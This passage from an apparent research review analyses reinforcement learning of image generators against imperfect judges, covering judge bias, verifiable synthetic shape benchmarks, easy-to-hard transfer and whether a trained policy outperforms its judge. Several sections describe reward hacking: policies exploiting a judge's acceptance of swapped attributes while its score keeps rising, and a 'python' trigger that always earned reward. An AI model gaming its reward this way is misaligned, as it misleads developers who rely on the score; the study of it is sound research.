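Suppose the untrained policy's pictures for a prompt are 30% correct, 49% missing an object and 21% swapped. The judge accepts 90% of the correct pictures, 10% of those with a missing object and 90% of the swapped ones. Its false positive rate over all the wrong pictures is

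$$\frac{0.49 \times 0.10 + 0.21 \times 0.90}{0.49 + 0.21} = 0.34$$

so its overall *J* is 0.90 − 0.34 = 0.56. If these errors were random, a *J* this high would be enough for the policy to approach 100% accuracy. But between correct pictures and those with a missing object, *J* is 0.80, and between correct and swapped pictures it is zero.

At the optimum that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* derives, pictures with missing objects disappear as the drift penalty shrinks towards zero, but correct and swapped pictures keep their starting ratio of 30 to 21. Accuracy therefore rises to at most 30/51, or 59%.

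The judge's overall *J* depends on which wrong pictures the policy draws, so a developer who measured it only once, before training, would wrongly expect steady progress. As missing objects become rarer, swaps make up more of the remaining errors, and the judge accepts nearly all swaps. With β at 0.2, only 2% of the pictures still lack an object, and *J* has dropped from 0.56 to 0.03.

Training without a drift penalty need not keep the ratio of 30 to 21. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that in a simple model of such training, the ratio between two outcomes *i* and *j* changes as

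$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where *a* is the advantage of each outcome. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one grows faster. Applied to the example, this favours correct pictures, because they start at 30% and swapped ones at 21%. By the time missing objects are down to 5%, about 67% of the pictures are correct, which is already more than 59%. But if the policy had started with 21% correct and 30% swapped pictures, only about 28% would be correct at that point. The judge has no influence on which of the two wins. Training just amplifies whichever the policy already preferred.

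Swapped pictures could also gain because they are easier to draw. Suppose a policy includes both fruits 60% of the time when it tries to draw a purple banana and a yellow plum, but 90% of the time when it uses the usual colours. With the judge above, trying for the purple banana earns 0.58 on average and using the usual colours earns 0.82. The policy would move towards the usual colours even though the judge scores complete pictures the same whichever fruit is purple. The formula for the optimum leaves out this effect because it lets training adjust the probability of each picture separately, while a real generator learns habits that affect many pictures at once. Training probably favoured the "python" trigger for the same reason, since the trigger always earned the reward and actually doing the arithmetic often failed.

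### A judge that slightly prefers swaps

Few judges will score correct and swapped pictures exactly alike. The table gives the share of correct pictures at the optimum for the judge above and two others, one that accepts slightly fewer swapped pictures and one that accepts slightly more.

| Drift penalty β | Accepts 85% of swaps | Accepts 90% | Accepts 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 49% | 48% |
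| 0.2 | 63% | 58% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 59% | 46% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 59% | 34% |
| 0.01 | over 99% | 59% | 1% |

Before training, the three judges have almost the same overall *J* (0.575, 0.560 and 0.545). But with a weak penalty, the first leads to nearly perfect binding and the last to almost none. The last column rises at first because the policy stops leaving out objects, then falls as the policy exploits the judge's preference for swaps. The judge's score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline.

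The preference may also differ between prompts. A judge biased towards yellow bananas could score correct pictures higher for one prompt and swapped pictures higher for another. Its *J* between the two kinds of picture might average zero across prompts, but training could bring the policy's accuracy close to 100% on some prompts and close to zero on others.

Dividing by the spread of the scores in each group can magnify a judge's small preferences. Suppose every picture in a group includes both objects, but half are correct and score 0.900, while half are swapped and score 0.905. Their advantages are −1 and +1, just as if the scores had been 0 and 1. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an illusory advantage and identifies it as a cause of reward hacking in image generators, whose judges often give similar pictures nearly identical scores. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models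 with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) proves that this division biases the advantage and can greatly overstate it. Its suggested remedies include leaving out prompts whose scores barely differ and adjusting or dropping the division. Dividing by the spread of the whole batch, as Flow-GRPO does, should also reduce the problem.

### From text to images

The experiments by Rad, Plesner, Egashira and their colleagues all used language models, on code, arithmetic and, in one small test, science questions. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The algebra of *J* should carry over to images for any judge that answers yes or no, because it doesn't depend on what the outputs are, but the amount of noise a policy can tolerate may not carry over. Even among language models, Gupta and Joshi report a case in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with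 30% of verdicts flipped, although *J* was still 0.4.

Image judges' errors are clearly not all random. Bhatnagar's detector-based judge missed a larger share of the untrained generator's correct pictures than of the trained one's, whereas random errors would have affected both equally. His vision-language judge had a different bias. It accepted a larger share of the incorrect pictures when a similar model had selected them. Contrastive models also make systematic errors on swapped colours, failing on them far more often than on new colours.

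An experiment on images also shows a policy exploiting a fixed judge. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, trained Scale-RAE, a model that understands and draws pictures, on scores from a frozen copy of its own understanding component. The judge's scores rose in all five runs, but the score on the GenEval benchmark fell by 7.6 points. The policy had not broken down, since the pictures stayed varied and looked normal, but they departed from the prompt in actions, relations and context. In one, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer.

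The judge also became less reliable as the policy drifted from its starting point. The correlation between its scores and the combined scores of three outside reward models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. When the judge shared its weights with the policy, so that training altered both, the GenEval score fell by 9.4 points.

Chen and Pan then froze the judge after a short warm-up, had it score noisy versions of each picture as well as the finished one, and replaced its score with the outside models' score for one picture in 16. This worked better than using the outside models for every picture, both on GenEval and on a benchmark of long prompts. As with the occasional exact checks in arithmetic, a small amount of independent evidence had a large effect. But the outside models, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, all scored near chance on spatial position in Su and colleagues' test. They can correct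 the judge's other errors, but they may share its errors on position.

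## Whether skill learned on simple, exactly checked scenes carries over

A policy can't exploit a judge's blind spots on scenes that fixed code scores correctly. A developer could therefore train only on such scenes, such as coloured shapes on a plain background, and hope that the skill carries over to scenes the code can't check. It might carry over to scenes with more objects, to kinds of relation the policy never practised, or to natural subjects such as people and furniture, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

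### Easy-to-hard generalization

The hope that skill learned on easy tasks carries over to harder ones predates its use with images. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) starts from reliable supervision that covers only easy tasks, whereas weak-to-strong generalization starts from unreliable labels. Models trained to imitate solutions to easy tasks often failed on hard ones, so the paper proposes training a judge on the easy tasks, then using it to select answers to the hard ones or to train a model to produce them.

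*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reported more encouraging results for direct training. Language models trained on easy data closed 70% to 100% of the gap between an unsupervised baseline and a model trained on hard data, although the benefit may shrink when the hard data is much harder than the easy data. Some models may also have memorised answers to the hard questions during pretraining.

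*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a problem with relying on an easier substitute task. The developer needs either a theory that predicts how the skill will generalise or a way to check results on the real task, but the lack of such a check was the reason for using a substitute. Rendered shapes partly avoid this problem because the code that checks two shapes can also check twenty. A researcher can therefore measure transfer to crowded scenes directly, using newly generated prompts whose answers the model can't have memorised.

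### Generating prompts that some picture can satisfy

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, built a training system on this idea. They needed prompts with many requirements that don't contradict each other, which is harder than it sounds. "A contains B", "B contains C" and "C contains A" are compatible in pairs but impossible together. Their generator avoids contradictions by starting from a scene:

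1. It places groups of circles, squares and triangles in eight colours at chosen positions and sizes.
2. It goes through a library of 46 kinds of requirement and lists those that are true of the scene. They cover colour and shape, counts, positions, relative sizes, and touching or containment.
3. It selects some of these requirements, and a template turns them into a prompt.
4. It renders the scene and keeps the prompt only if the verifier accepts this picture, then rejects the same picture after the generator alters one requirement.

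Each task has a complexity score. The colour, shape and exact count of a group of *n* objects each add 1 + log₂ *n*, and most relations add 1 + log₂ *m*, where *m* is the total number of objects they compare. "A red square left of a blue circle" scores 8, with 3 for each object and 2 for the relation. The main benchmark has 10,000 tasks with scores from 3 to 48.

### How the verifier reads a picture

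The verifier contains no learned model. It sorts pixels into colours by hue, joins neighbouring pixels of the same colour into regions, and classifies each region as a circle, square or triangle from its outline. It then looks for regions that match each requested group in both colour and shape. The code binds attributes to objects, much as it does in GenEval's detector pipeline.

To check that group A is left of group B, the verifier subtracts A's average horizontal position from B's and compares the difference δ with a margin *m*:

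$$\delta = \bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A, \qquad \text{pass if } \delta \ge m, \qquad q = \min\!\big(1, \max(0, \delta/m)\big)$$

Here *q* is the partial credit. Suppose the picture is 512 pixels wide and the margin is 24 pixels.

| Red square's centre | Blue circle's centre | δ | Verdict | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 380 | 250 | Pass | 1 |
| 250 | 262 | 12 | Fail | 0.5 |
| 380 | 130 | −250 | Fail | 0 |

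If the colours are swapped, the picture has no red square to measure and fails however its shapes are arranged.

The verifier combines its checks into two scores. If *d*ₐ is 1 when requirement *a* passes and 0 when it fails, and *w*ₐ is a fixed weight, they are

$$r_{\text{exact}} = \prod_a d_a, \qquad r_{\text{dense}} = \psi \sum_a w_a\, q_a$$

The exact score measures accuracy on the benchmark, and the dense score trains the policy. The factor ψ lowers the dense score for wrong counts, failed relations and unrequested objects, so a policy can't get most of the reward by meeting a few easy requirements. One part of ψ is 1 minus the ratio of unrequested to requested objects. In a picture with swapped colours, both objects are unrequested, so this part is 1 − 2/2 = 0 and the picture scores 0. A picture with only the red square, and no circle, scores a little under 0.1. An average over sub-questions,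 by contrast, gives the swapped picture a higher score than the incomplete one.

The verifier always gives the same picture the same verdict, but that verdict can be wrong. Li, Han and colleagues used 3,947 human decisions to set boundaries such as where purple becomes pink. In an audit of 508 generated pictures, each tested on one requirement, the verifier's verdict matched a person's 89.4% of the time. After further tuning on those pictures, the match rose to 94.7%, which probably overstates the verifier's accuracy on new ones. A policy trained with this verifier could learn to exploit the remaining errors, but it doesn't seem to have gained much that way. In blind comparisons on shape prompts, people preferred the trained policy's pictures to the untrained one's 93.3% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

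### How the strongest generators do

OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 solved 86.9% of the benchmark. Its score fell from 97.7% on the simplest fifth of the tasks to 65.7% on the most complex. FLUX.2-dev, the best generator with public weights, solved 19.2% of the benchmark. A harder set of 720 tasks, with complexity from 45 to 80, separates the leaders more clearly. GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 21.4% of these tasks, and GPT-Image-2 solved 10.3%.

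The models failed mostly on requirements about whole groups, rather than on binding colours to shapes. Even on the harder set, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst passed 99% of the checks that a group had the right colour and shape together, and the average over seven commercial models was 92%. But on average they passed only 31% of the checks that two groups had equal numbers and 34% of the checks that each object in one group contained a different object from another group. They also added things that weren't in the prompt, and even the best model avoided this in only 62% of its pictures. Gemini models occasionally refused a prompt as contradictory, in one case on the mistaken grounds that nine squares couldn't form a single column without all being in the same row.

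### From a few objects to many

Li, Han and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, using the verifier's dense score as the reward. They trained one version on 100,000 easy tasks with complexity of at most 20. Each of these tasks specified the colours, shapes and counts of its objects and added at most one other kind of requirement, such as a relation. They trained another version on 100,000 tasks as varied and complex as the benchmark's own. The table shows how often each version met every requirement.

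| Complexity | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on matched tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–16 | 12.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| 16–21 | 1.2% | 45.5% | 59.2% |
| 21–26 | 0.4% | 17.5% | 45.6% |
| 26–31 | 0.1% | 8.4% | 38.4% |
| 31–48 | 0.0% | 1.4% | 21.8% |
| All | 2.8% | 28.3% | 46.6% |

Every task in the three hardest ranges is more complex than any easy training task, yet easy training raised accuracy there by 17.2, 8.3 and 1.4 points. So the skill carries over to larger scenes, but the benefit fades quickly. Training on matched tasks did much better on hard scenes and no worse on the simplest ones.

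The policy trained on easy tasks did better on individual requirements than on whole scenes. For counts in the three hardest ranges, it closed 79% of the gap between the untrained and matched policies in partial credit, but only 55% in how often every count in a picture was right. For relations, the figures were 64% and 46%. Li, Han and colleagues conclude that training on easy tasks makes single requirements reliable, while training on large scenes teaches composition.

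However, this pattern could arise simply because success rates on individual requirements multiply. Suppose three policies meet each requirement 60%, 90% and 98% of the time, independently. On single requirements, the middle policy closes 79% of the gap between the other two. In scenes with eight requirements, the three policies succeed 2%, 43% and 85% of the time, so the middle policy closes only 50% of the gap. None of these hypothetical policies has a separate skill of composition. The matched policy may have learned one, or it may just make fewer mistakes on each object in a crowded scene. Testing this would require comparing each policy's rate of fully correct scenes with the rate expected from its individual errors.

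### Practising skills separately

Language models offer more evidence on what a policy must practise before it can combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models to update data structures such as lists and search trees, some on single operations and others on sequences of them. Practising single operations often improved them but did little for sequences, while practising sequences improved both. The difference was largest on a task where separate calculations had to be merged. All the models were almost perfect on its single steps, but the accuracy of those that had practised only single steps soon fell to near zero on the whole task as it grew longer.

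He and colleagues explain this with a bound. If a model makes an error on a fraction ε of its practice steps and a task has *T* steps, then

$$P(\text{failure}) \le C_T\, \varepsilon, \qquad C_T \ge T$$

The factor *C*ₜ measures how well practice covered the situations that arise during the full task. If coverage is even, it equals *T*, so a 2% error rate allows up to 20% failures over ten steps. It is larger if the full task often involves situations that were rare in practice, and if practice never included them, a low error rate puts no limit on failures in the full task. The bound doesn't apply directly to an image generator, which doesn't place its objects one after another. But a generator that has only drawn two shapes at a time has also had no practice at fitting a tenth shape among nine others.

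*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately nearly always failed on problems that needed both. A small amount of practice at combining skills seems to change this:

- Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of text. Reinforcement learning on combinations of these functions then taught it to apply new combinations, including longer ones than it had practised. Imitation training on the same data did not.
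- In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of chained problems raised accuracy on chains of three at all four model sizes. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, went from 40% to 69%, and the largest, with 30 billion, from 58% to 78%.
- *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that a model that already had the basic skills needed less than a tenth of the combined examples to learn to put them together.
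- *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) likewise concludes that basic skills are necessary but not sufficient, and that models must also meet them inside combinations.

This may explain why the easy shape tasks worked as well as they did. Even "a red square left of a blue circle" is a small combination, because the policy must bind two colours and place two objects in one picture. Practice with one coloured shape at a time might have carried over much less.

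Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create the ability to combine skills or only extend it. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, trained a small model on arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols. If its earlier imitation training had included two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part. They note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, also find that imitation training creates the ability and reinforcement learning only maintains it. By contrast, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports that a model learned to solve problems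 it had rarely solved before reinforcement learning, even with many more attempts.

The structure of a combination matters as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The trained skill carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to new arrangements of the steps, but the model stayed unreliable on some lopsided arrangements no deeper than ones it had mastered.

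Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found a case where practice on easy problems made models worse at harder ones. Their models had already learned to solve problems of two to five steps by imitation. Reinforcement learning on more problems of that length lowered accuracy on problems of six to nine steps from 57% to 48% for models that had learned one solution method, and from 25% to 18% for those that had learned another. The image generator, by contrast, had plenty to learn from the simplest shape tasks because it initially solved only 12% of them. More easy scenes will probably add little once a policy has mastered them.

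### A vision-language model that can't combine what it learned

Combining skills can be harder with pictures than with text. In *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL on two separate tasks, adding up the areas of shapes and finding the shape nearest to a given one on a grid. They then asked for the combined area of a shape and its nearest neighbour, which no training example had required. The model read a description of the scene in one version of the experiment and saw a picture in the other. The table gives accuracy on the combined task.

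| Training on the separate tasks | Text, 3B model | Text, 7B model | Pictures, 3B model | Pictures, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 46.4% | 5.8% | 13.0% |
| Imitating worked solutions | 0.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 93.0% | 81.2% | 17.4% | 31.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with captions and step rewards | | | 28.6% | 52.8% |

With text, reinforcement learning on separate skills was enough for the combined task, but the models could already do that task almost half the time before this training. They rarely could with pictures, and training helped much less. This fits the view that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens combinations a model already sometimes gets right.

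Weak individual skills explain only part of the failure with pictures. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model answered 74.6% of the area questions and 83.2% of the position questions correctly. If combining the two skills had added no errors, it would have answered about 62% of the combined questions correctly, twice its actual score.

In the last row of the table, the model had to describe the picture before reasoning, and it earned rewards for correct intermediate results, such as the area of one shape. Its separate skills barely changed, but it lost much less accuracy when it combined them. Descriptions alone did not help with the combined task (28.0%), and rewards for intermediate results alone helped somewhat (39.6%). Rewarding the parts of an answer can therefore improve how a model combines them, at least when the model also describes what it sees.

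These models answer questions rather than draw pictures, so the result applies most directly to training a better judge. But it is also a reason not to assume that a policy trained on colours in some scenes and positions in others will get both right in one picture.

### New kinds of relation

The shape experiments provide little evidence about relations that a policy never practised, because the easy training tasks cover the same broad types of requirement as the benchmark, and the policy practises the four directions that GenEval tests on the shapes. A proper test would leave some relations out of training, say "inside" and "between", and then measure how well the policy handles them. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a generator trained on scenes of this kind.

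Tests of models that answer questions offer limited evidence. Li, Zhang and colleagues changed "nearest" to "farthest" and "total area" to "largest area" in their questions, without training the models further. The 7B model trained by reinforcement learning answered 83.8% of the new position questions and 95% of the new area questions correctly. Both changes reuse the old calculation, since a model that compares distances to find the smallest can also find the largest. When He and colleagues tested their models on tasks that needed skills absent from training, such as working in several dimensions, they found only modest gains. In *OMEGA*, accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of solution.

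A generator that has learned "left of" might pick up "far to the left of" with little extra training, but "holding" depends on hands and grips, which scenes of flat shapes don't contain. This is an extrapolation from models that answer in words.

### From shapes to natural images

The evidence for transfer to natural subjects is better. Li, Han and colleagues tested their policies on ordinary prompts and compared them with a policy trained on questions from GenEval 2, whose prompts name real objects.

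| Training reward | Shape benchmark | GenEval | GenEval 2 | Rendering text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 61.6% | 23.7% | 47.6% |
| Easy shapes | 28.3% | 72.9% | 26.8% | 58.7% |
| Matched shapes | 46.6% | 70.9% | 36.0% | 53.6% |
| GenEval 2 | 3.9% | 68.8% | 45.4% | 50.1% |
| GenEval 2 and easy shapes | 21.8% | 71.8% | 47.8% | 53.2% |
| GenEval 2 and matched shapes | 33.5% | 71.2% | 49.1% | 51.0% |

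Training on simple shapes raised the GenEval score by 11 points. Flow-GRPO gains more by training on GenEval's own checks, but the shape result is better evidence that the skill carries over, because GenEval's detector played no part in the training. Shape training may still have made pictures plainer and the objects in them easier to detect.

The policy trained on easy shapes also beat the one trained on GenEval 2's questions, by 15 points on position and 10 on counting. On prompts for two objects in different colours, it led by only 2.5 points. Positioning and counting therefore carried over best, and there is much less evidence that binding colours to objects did.

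Some of the improvement must come from something other than composition, because text rendering also improved by 11 points even though no shape prompt asked for text. Training may have made the policy follow prompts more closely in general, or it may just have made its pictures cleaner.

The result for the easy tasks is less encouraging on GenEval 2, where they brought a gain of 3 points, too small to mean much on 80 prompts. The matched tasks brought 12 points, which suggests that practice with crowded scenes helps with longer natural prompts even though it adds nothing on GenEval's short ones. In the opposite direction, training on GenEval 2's questions raised the shape score by only one point, so a policy can get much better at a benchmark of natural prompts without learning to place plain shapes precisely.

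People preferred the policy trained on easy shapes to the untrained one 71.6% of the time on 160 natural prompts, with a 95% interval from 65.9% to 77.1%. They chose the picture they liked better for each prompt without checking each requirement, so this shows that the training did no general harm, not that it taught composition. But automatic ratings of visual appeal fell slightly, and in one example the policy drew a vase as a flat, unshaded shape. Mixing shape tasks with GenEval 2's questions restored the shading, and people preferred the mixture to training on GenEval 2 alone 58.6% of the time.

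*dFlowGRPO* (2026) used GenEval's checks as the reward and found, as Flow-GRPO had, that compositional skill carries over to new objects. After the generator FUDOKI trained on prompts with 60 kinds of object, its GenEval-style score on prompts with 20 other kinds rose from 56% to 77%. Its score for position rose from 32% to 71%, and its score for two-colour prompts from 56% to 76%. Drawing larger numbers of objects was harder than drawing new kinds. When Liu and colleagues trained a generator to draw two to four objects and then asked for five or six, it drew the right number 48% of the time.

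All the shape-training results come from one generator, whose shapes are flat, separate and evenly coloured. Natural scenes have shadows, overlap and multicoloured objects.

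## Whether a trained policy has been shown to exceed its judge

A policy that draws new scenes correctly after training may have learned something new, or it may just draw more often what it already drew occasionally. Comparing it with its judge's best-of-N picks helps distinguish the two. Bhatnagar's study of the public Flow-GRPO policy comes closest to this comparison. That policy was trained with GenEval's detector pipeline as its judge. Of the study's 398 test prompts, 258 ask for harder combinations of objects that the judge can recognize, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza". The other 140 use everyday objects that it can't recognize, such as crowns and sunflowers.

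### The policy against its own judge's picks

In the main comparison, a separate vision-language model chose among the untrained generator's pictures. For the 258 prompts with known objects, Bhatnagar also used the training judge to choose.

| Picture | Correct |
|---|---|
| One from the untrained generator | 27.2% |
| Best of 16, chosen by PickScore | 31.7% |
| Best of 16, chosen by the training judge | 43.2% |
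| Best of 16, chosen by a vision-language model | 46.0% |
| One from the trained policy | 54.6% |
| Best of 16, chosen by the graders themselves | 67.0% |

The trained policy's pictures scored 11 points higher than those its own judge picked, and the judge's picks still scored lower when it had 32 pictures to choose from. This is the most direct evidence that a policy can exceed its judge in the selection sense, but it depends on how Bhatnagar graded the pictures.

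Two automatic graders had to accept a picture for it to count as correct. One was Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered sub-questions. The other was a new detector combined with GenEval's rules and the same CLIP colour classifier that the training judge uses. When people labelled pictures for the known-object prompts, this pair of graders turned out to accept 81% of the trained policy's correct pictures but only 68% of the correct ones that the vision-language model had picked from the untrained generator. They also accepted 7% and 10% of the wrong ones. If *a* is the share of pictures the graders accept, the true share of correct pictures is

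$$p = \frac{a - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This gives about 64% for the trained policy and 57% for the judge's picks, so the lead shrinks from 11 points to about 8. With the error rates from a second round of human labels, the lead is about 10. These rates may not fit the training judge's picks exactly, since a detector may make fewer errors on its own kind of picks. If so, the true lead would be larger.

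The few human labels for the judge's picks suggest a smaller lead. One person checked the picks for 80 of the known-object prompts and found 63.8% correct. In three rounds of labelling, people checked one picture from the trained model for each of the 258 prompts and found 65% to 69% correct, which would make the lead between 1 and 5 points. But the two figures come from different sets of prompts and mostly from different people, and the 63.8% is uncertain by about 10 points either way because it covers only 80 prompts. The human labels therefore neither confirm the 11-point lead nor rule it out.

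The judge's score is an average of partial credits, so several of the 16 pictures can tie for the top score, and Bhatnagar's calculation then amounts to choosing among them at random. This is a fair way to measure what training adds to the judge's scores, because a policy in training can't learn from tied scores which picture is right either. But a developer could do better without training, for example by having a second model break the ties.

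The training code also had a bug that swapped the red and blue channels in the pictures it gave the judge's detector. This lowered the untrained generator's GenEval score by 3 points but barely affected the trained policy's, so a corrected judge might have chosen slightly better.

A second task gave the opposite result. Bhatnagar tested a policy that Liu and colleagues had trained to render text with a text reader as the judge. A single picture from the trained policy was correct for 57.5% of prompts, compared with 32.8% for a single picture from the untrained model. When the same text reader chose among pictures from the untrained model, it needed fewer than six to match the trained policy. The trained policy therefore did not exceed its judge in the selection sense at 16 pictures, probably because the text reader chooses well and a judge that chooses badly is easier to exceed.

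### What people found for each type of prompt

People graded the main comparison twice, each time on a new random sample of pictures. The table shows the second round, which Bhatnagar had planned before sampling the pictures. The differences in the first round were within 6 points of those in the table.

| Prompt type | Prompts | One trained picture | Vision-language model's pick from 16 untrained |
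|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and position, known objects | 60 | 88% | 50% |
| Position, new objects | 19 | 95% | 53% |
| Three coloured objects, known | 60 | 80% | 72% |
| Two coloured objects, new | 21 | 95% | 95% |
| Three objects, known | 60 | 85% | 85% |
| Two kinds of object, each with a count | 60 | 15% | 33% |

The trained policy did much better on position than a model choosing among 16 pictures from the untrained policy. On prompts for three coloured objects, which test binding most directly, human raters gave the trained policy an advantage of 8 points, with a 95% interval from 5 points behind to 20 ahead. Under the automatic graders, the advantage on the same pictures was 18 points. The human ratings therefore don't clearly show that training improved colour binding more than choosing among 16 pictures did. The trained policy did worse when there were two kinds of object to count,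 perhaps because its training prompts had asked it to count only one kind at a time. On the remaining types of prompt, the two were about equal.

The model that chose the pictures may have failed to select correct ones, so people looked through up to eight pictures from the untrained model for each prompt until they found a correct one. They found one for only 52% of the 79 position prompts, while a single picture from the trained model was correct for 92%. For the other 38 position prompts, none of the eight pictures was correct, so no judge could have chosen a correct one. For the remaining 319 prompts, at least one of three pictures from the untrained model was correct 76% of the time, the same rate as for a single picture from the trained model.

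This method slightly favours the untrained generator. One person judged each series and stopped at the first picture they accepted, so the untrained generator had up to eight chances to benefit from a mistake. This strengthens the result on position, where the policy exceeds what any judge could select from eight pictures, but weakens the result elsewhere.

The new objects also offer some evidence for the blind-spot sense, because training made the policy accurate on prompts where its judge is at chance. The training judge can't recognise a crown or a sunflower, so its verdict on "a crown right of a sunflower" carries no information (its Youden's J is zero). On the 19 position prompts of this kind, the automatic graders accepted 22% of the untrained generator's pictures and 92% of the trained policy's. People accepted 89% and 95% of the trained policy's pictures in the two rounds.

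But this kind of blind spot is easy for a policy to overcome. The judge could check "right of" for the objects it recognized, and it never gave the policy misleading scores for crowns. A judge that scored swapped cubes and spheres as correct throughout training would be a much harder test.

### Whether training adds skill or sharpens it

Researchers have debated a similar question about language models using pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that every line of reasoning in the trained models already occurred in the untrained ones, and that the trained models could no longer solve some problems that the untrained ones could. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that standard training mostly redistributes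 existing ability, because a problem with no correct attempts provides nothing to reinforce. It proposes that a model has gained new ability if, given the same large number of attempts as before training, it solves problems that it could not solve then.

Zhang and Liu applied this test to Flow-GRPO one skill at a time. They call a gain "sharpening" if a modest number of pictures from the untrained generator would have matched it, and "unlocking" if even many would not. The gains on single objects, pairs of objects, counts and colours were sharpening, as one picture from the trained policy did as well as 4 to 10 from the untrained generator. The gain on spatial relations was unlocking. Zhang and Liu drew 128 pictures per prompt from the untrained generator on the 31 spatial prompts it had failed 32 times. Among pictures that contained both objects, it arranged them correctly in 5%, compared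 with 98% for the trained policy.

Binding fell in between. The trained policy gave two objects the right colours in 79% of its pictures, which is about the chance that at least one of eight pictures from the untrained generator is right. On the ten binding prompts that the untrained generator had failed 32 times, the trained policy succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 93% on the 31 spatial prompts. Under GenEval's official rule, which also accepts pictures with extra objects, binding counts as merely sharpened.

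Zhang and Liu also trained their own policies to see which kind of gain comes first. After 26,000 training pictures for spatial prompts, the policy had improved only as much as the untrained model would with one or two extra pictures per prompt. After 78,000, it solved previously unsolved prompts 45% of the time when both objects in the prompt had appeared in training, and 14% of the time when neither had. A rising score early in training is therefore weak evidence of a new skill. These were single runs on one graphics card, and the public policy was trained for much longer.

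All these results rely on the detector that trained the policy. Bhatnagar had people check which prompts each model could solve within 128 tries. Both models solved 362 prompts, neither solved 13, the trained policy alone solved 20, and the untrained generator alone solved 3. When given 1,024 tries, the untrained generator solved ten of the 20 it had failed. It may have solved a few more, because people checked only the pictures that the automatic graders accepted. So for at least half of those 20 prompts, training turned a very rare success into a frequent one. Eight of the ten that the untrained generator still failed combine a position with unusual colours, such as "a black oven right of a blue banana".

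The training objective also provides a test for sharpening. If training only reweighted each prompt's existing pictures, training against a judge that scores correct pictures 1 and wrong ones 0 would multiply the odds of a correct picture by the same factor, exp(1/β), for every prompt. Bhatnagar estimated an average factor of six, but the increase varied far more between prompts than chance would explain, and it was larger where the untrained generator was weak. If the increase had been uniform, 61.5% of the trained policy's pictures would have been correct, but 68.0% were. Bhatnagar's method of estimating the increase accounts for only about 1.7 points of that difference. Training therefore did more than reweight each prompt's pictures separately, which fits the evidence that policies learn from one prompt how to draw another.

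Training also seems to have changed the layout more than the details. On 33 prompts with large gains, Bhatnagar had one model start each picture and the other finish it. 89% of the gain remained when the trained policy ran only the first 8 of 40 steps, compared with 30% when it ran only the last 32.

*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) presents the strongest evidence that a model can also lose something through training. Wang and Ying gave both models the same number of tries on GenEval 2 and kept the highest-scoring picture from each.

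| Pictures per prompt | Untrained generator | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 |

The trained policy starts ahead but falls behind at about 32 pictures. Three other training methods and a second generator, BAGEL, showed the same pattern. Wang and Ying explain it with an exact formula. Let *Q*(*u*) be the score that a share *u* of a model's pictures fall below, and let Δ*Q*(*u*) be the change that training makes to it, averaged over prompts. The trained policy's lead with *N* pictures is then

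$$A_N = \int_0^1 \Delta Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

With one picture, every part of the range counts equally, but with 128, about 72% of the weight falls on the top 1% of pictures. Training had improved typical pictures but made the best ones slightly worse. This loss is not an inevitable result of training. When Wang and Ying changed the objective to reward the best of several pictures, the policy scored 0.229 with one picture and 0.700 with 128, ahead of the untrained generator at both.

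Qwen3-VL-8B both chose and graded the pictures in this comparison. It had played no part in training Flow-GRPO, so the result concerns what training added rather than whether the policy exceeded its own judge. The order also reversed when one vision-language model chose the pictures and another graded them. But a search through 128 pictures can also find ones that such models wrongly accept, and the untrained generator's more varied pictures may give the search more chances to find them. Without human labels on the chosen pictures, it is hard to say how much of the reversal is real.

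### How the graders distort the answer

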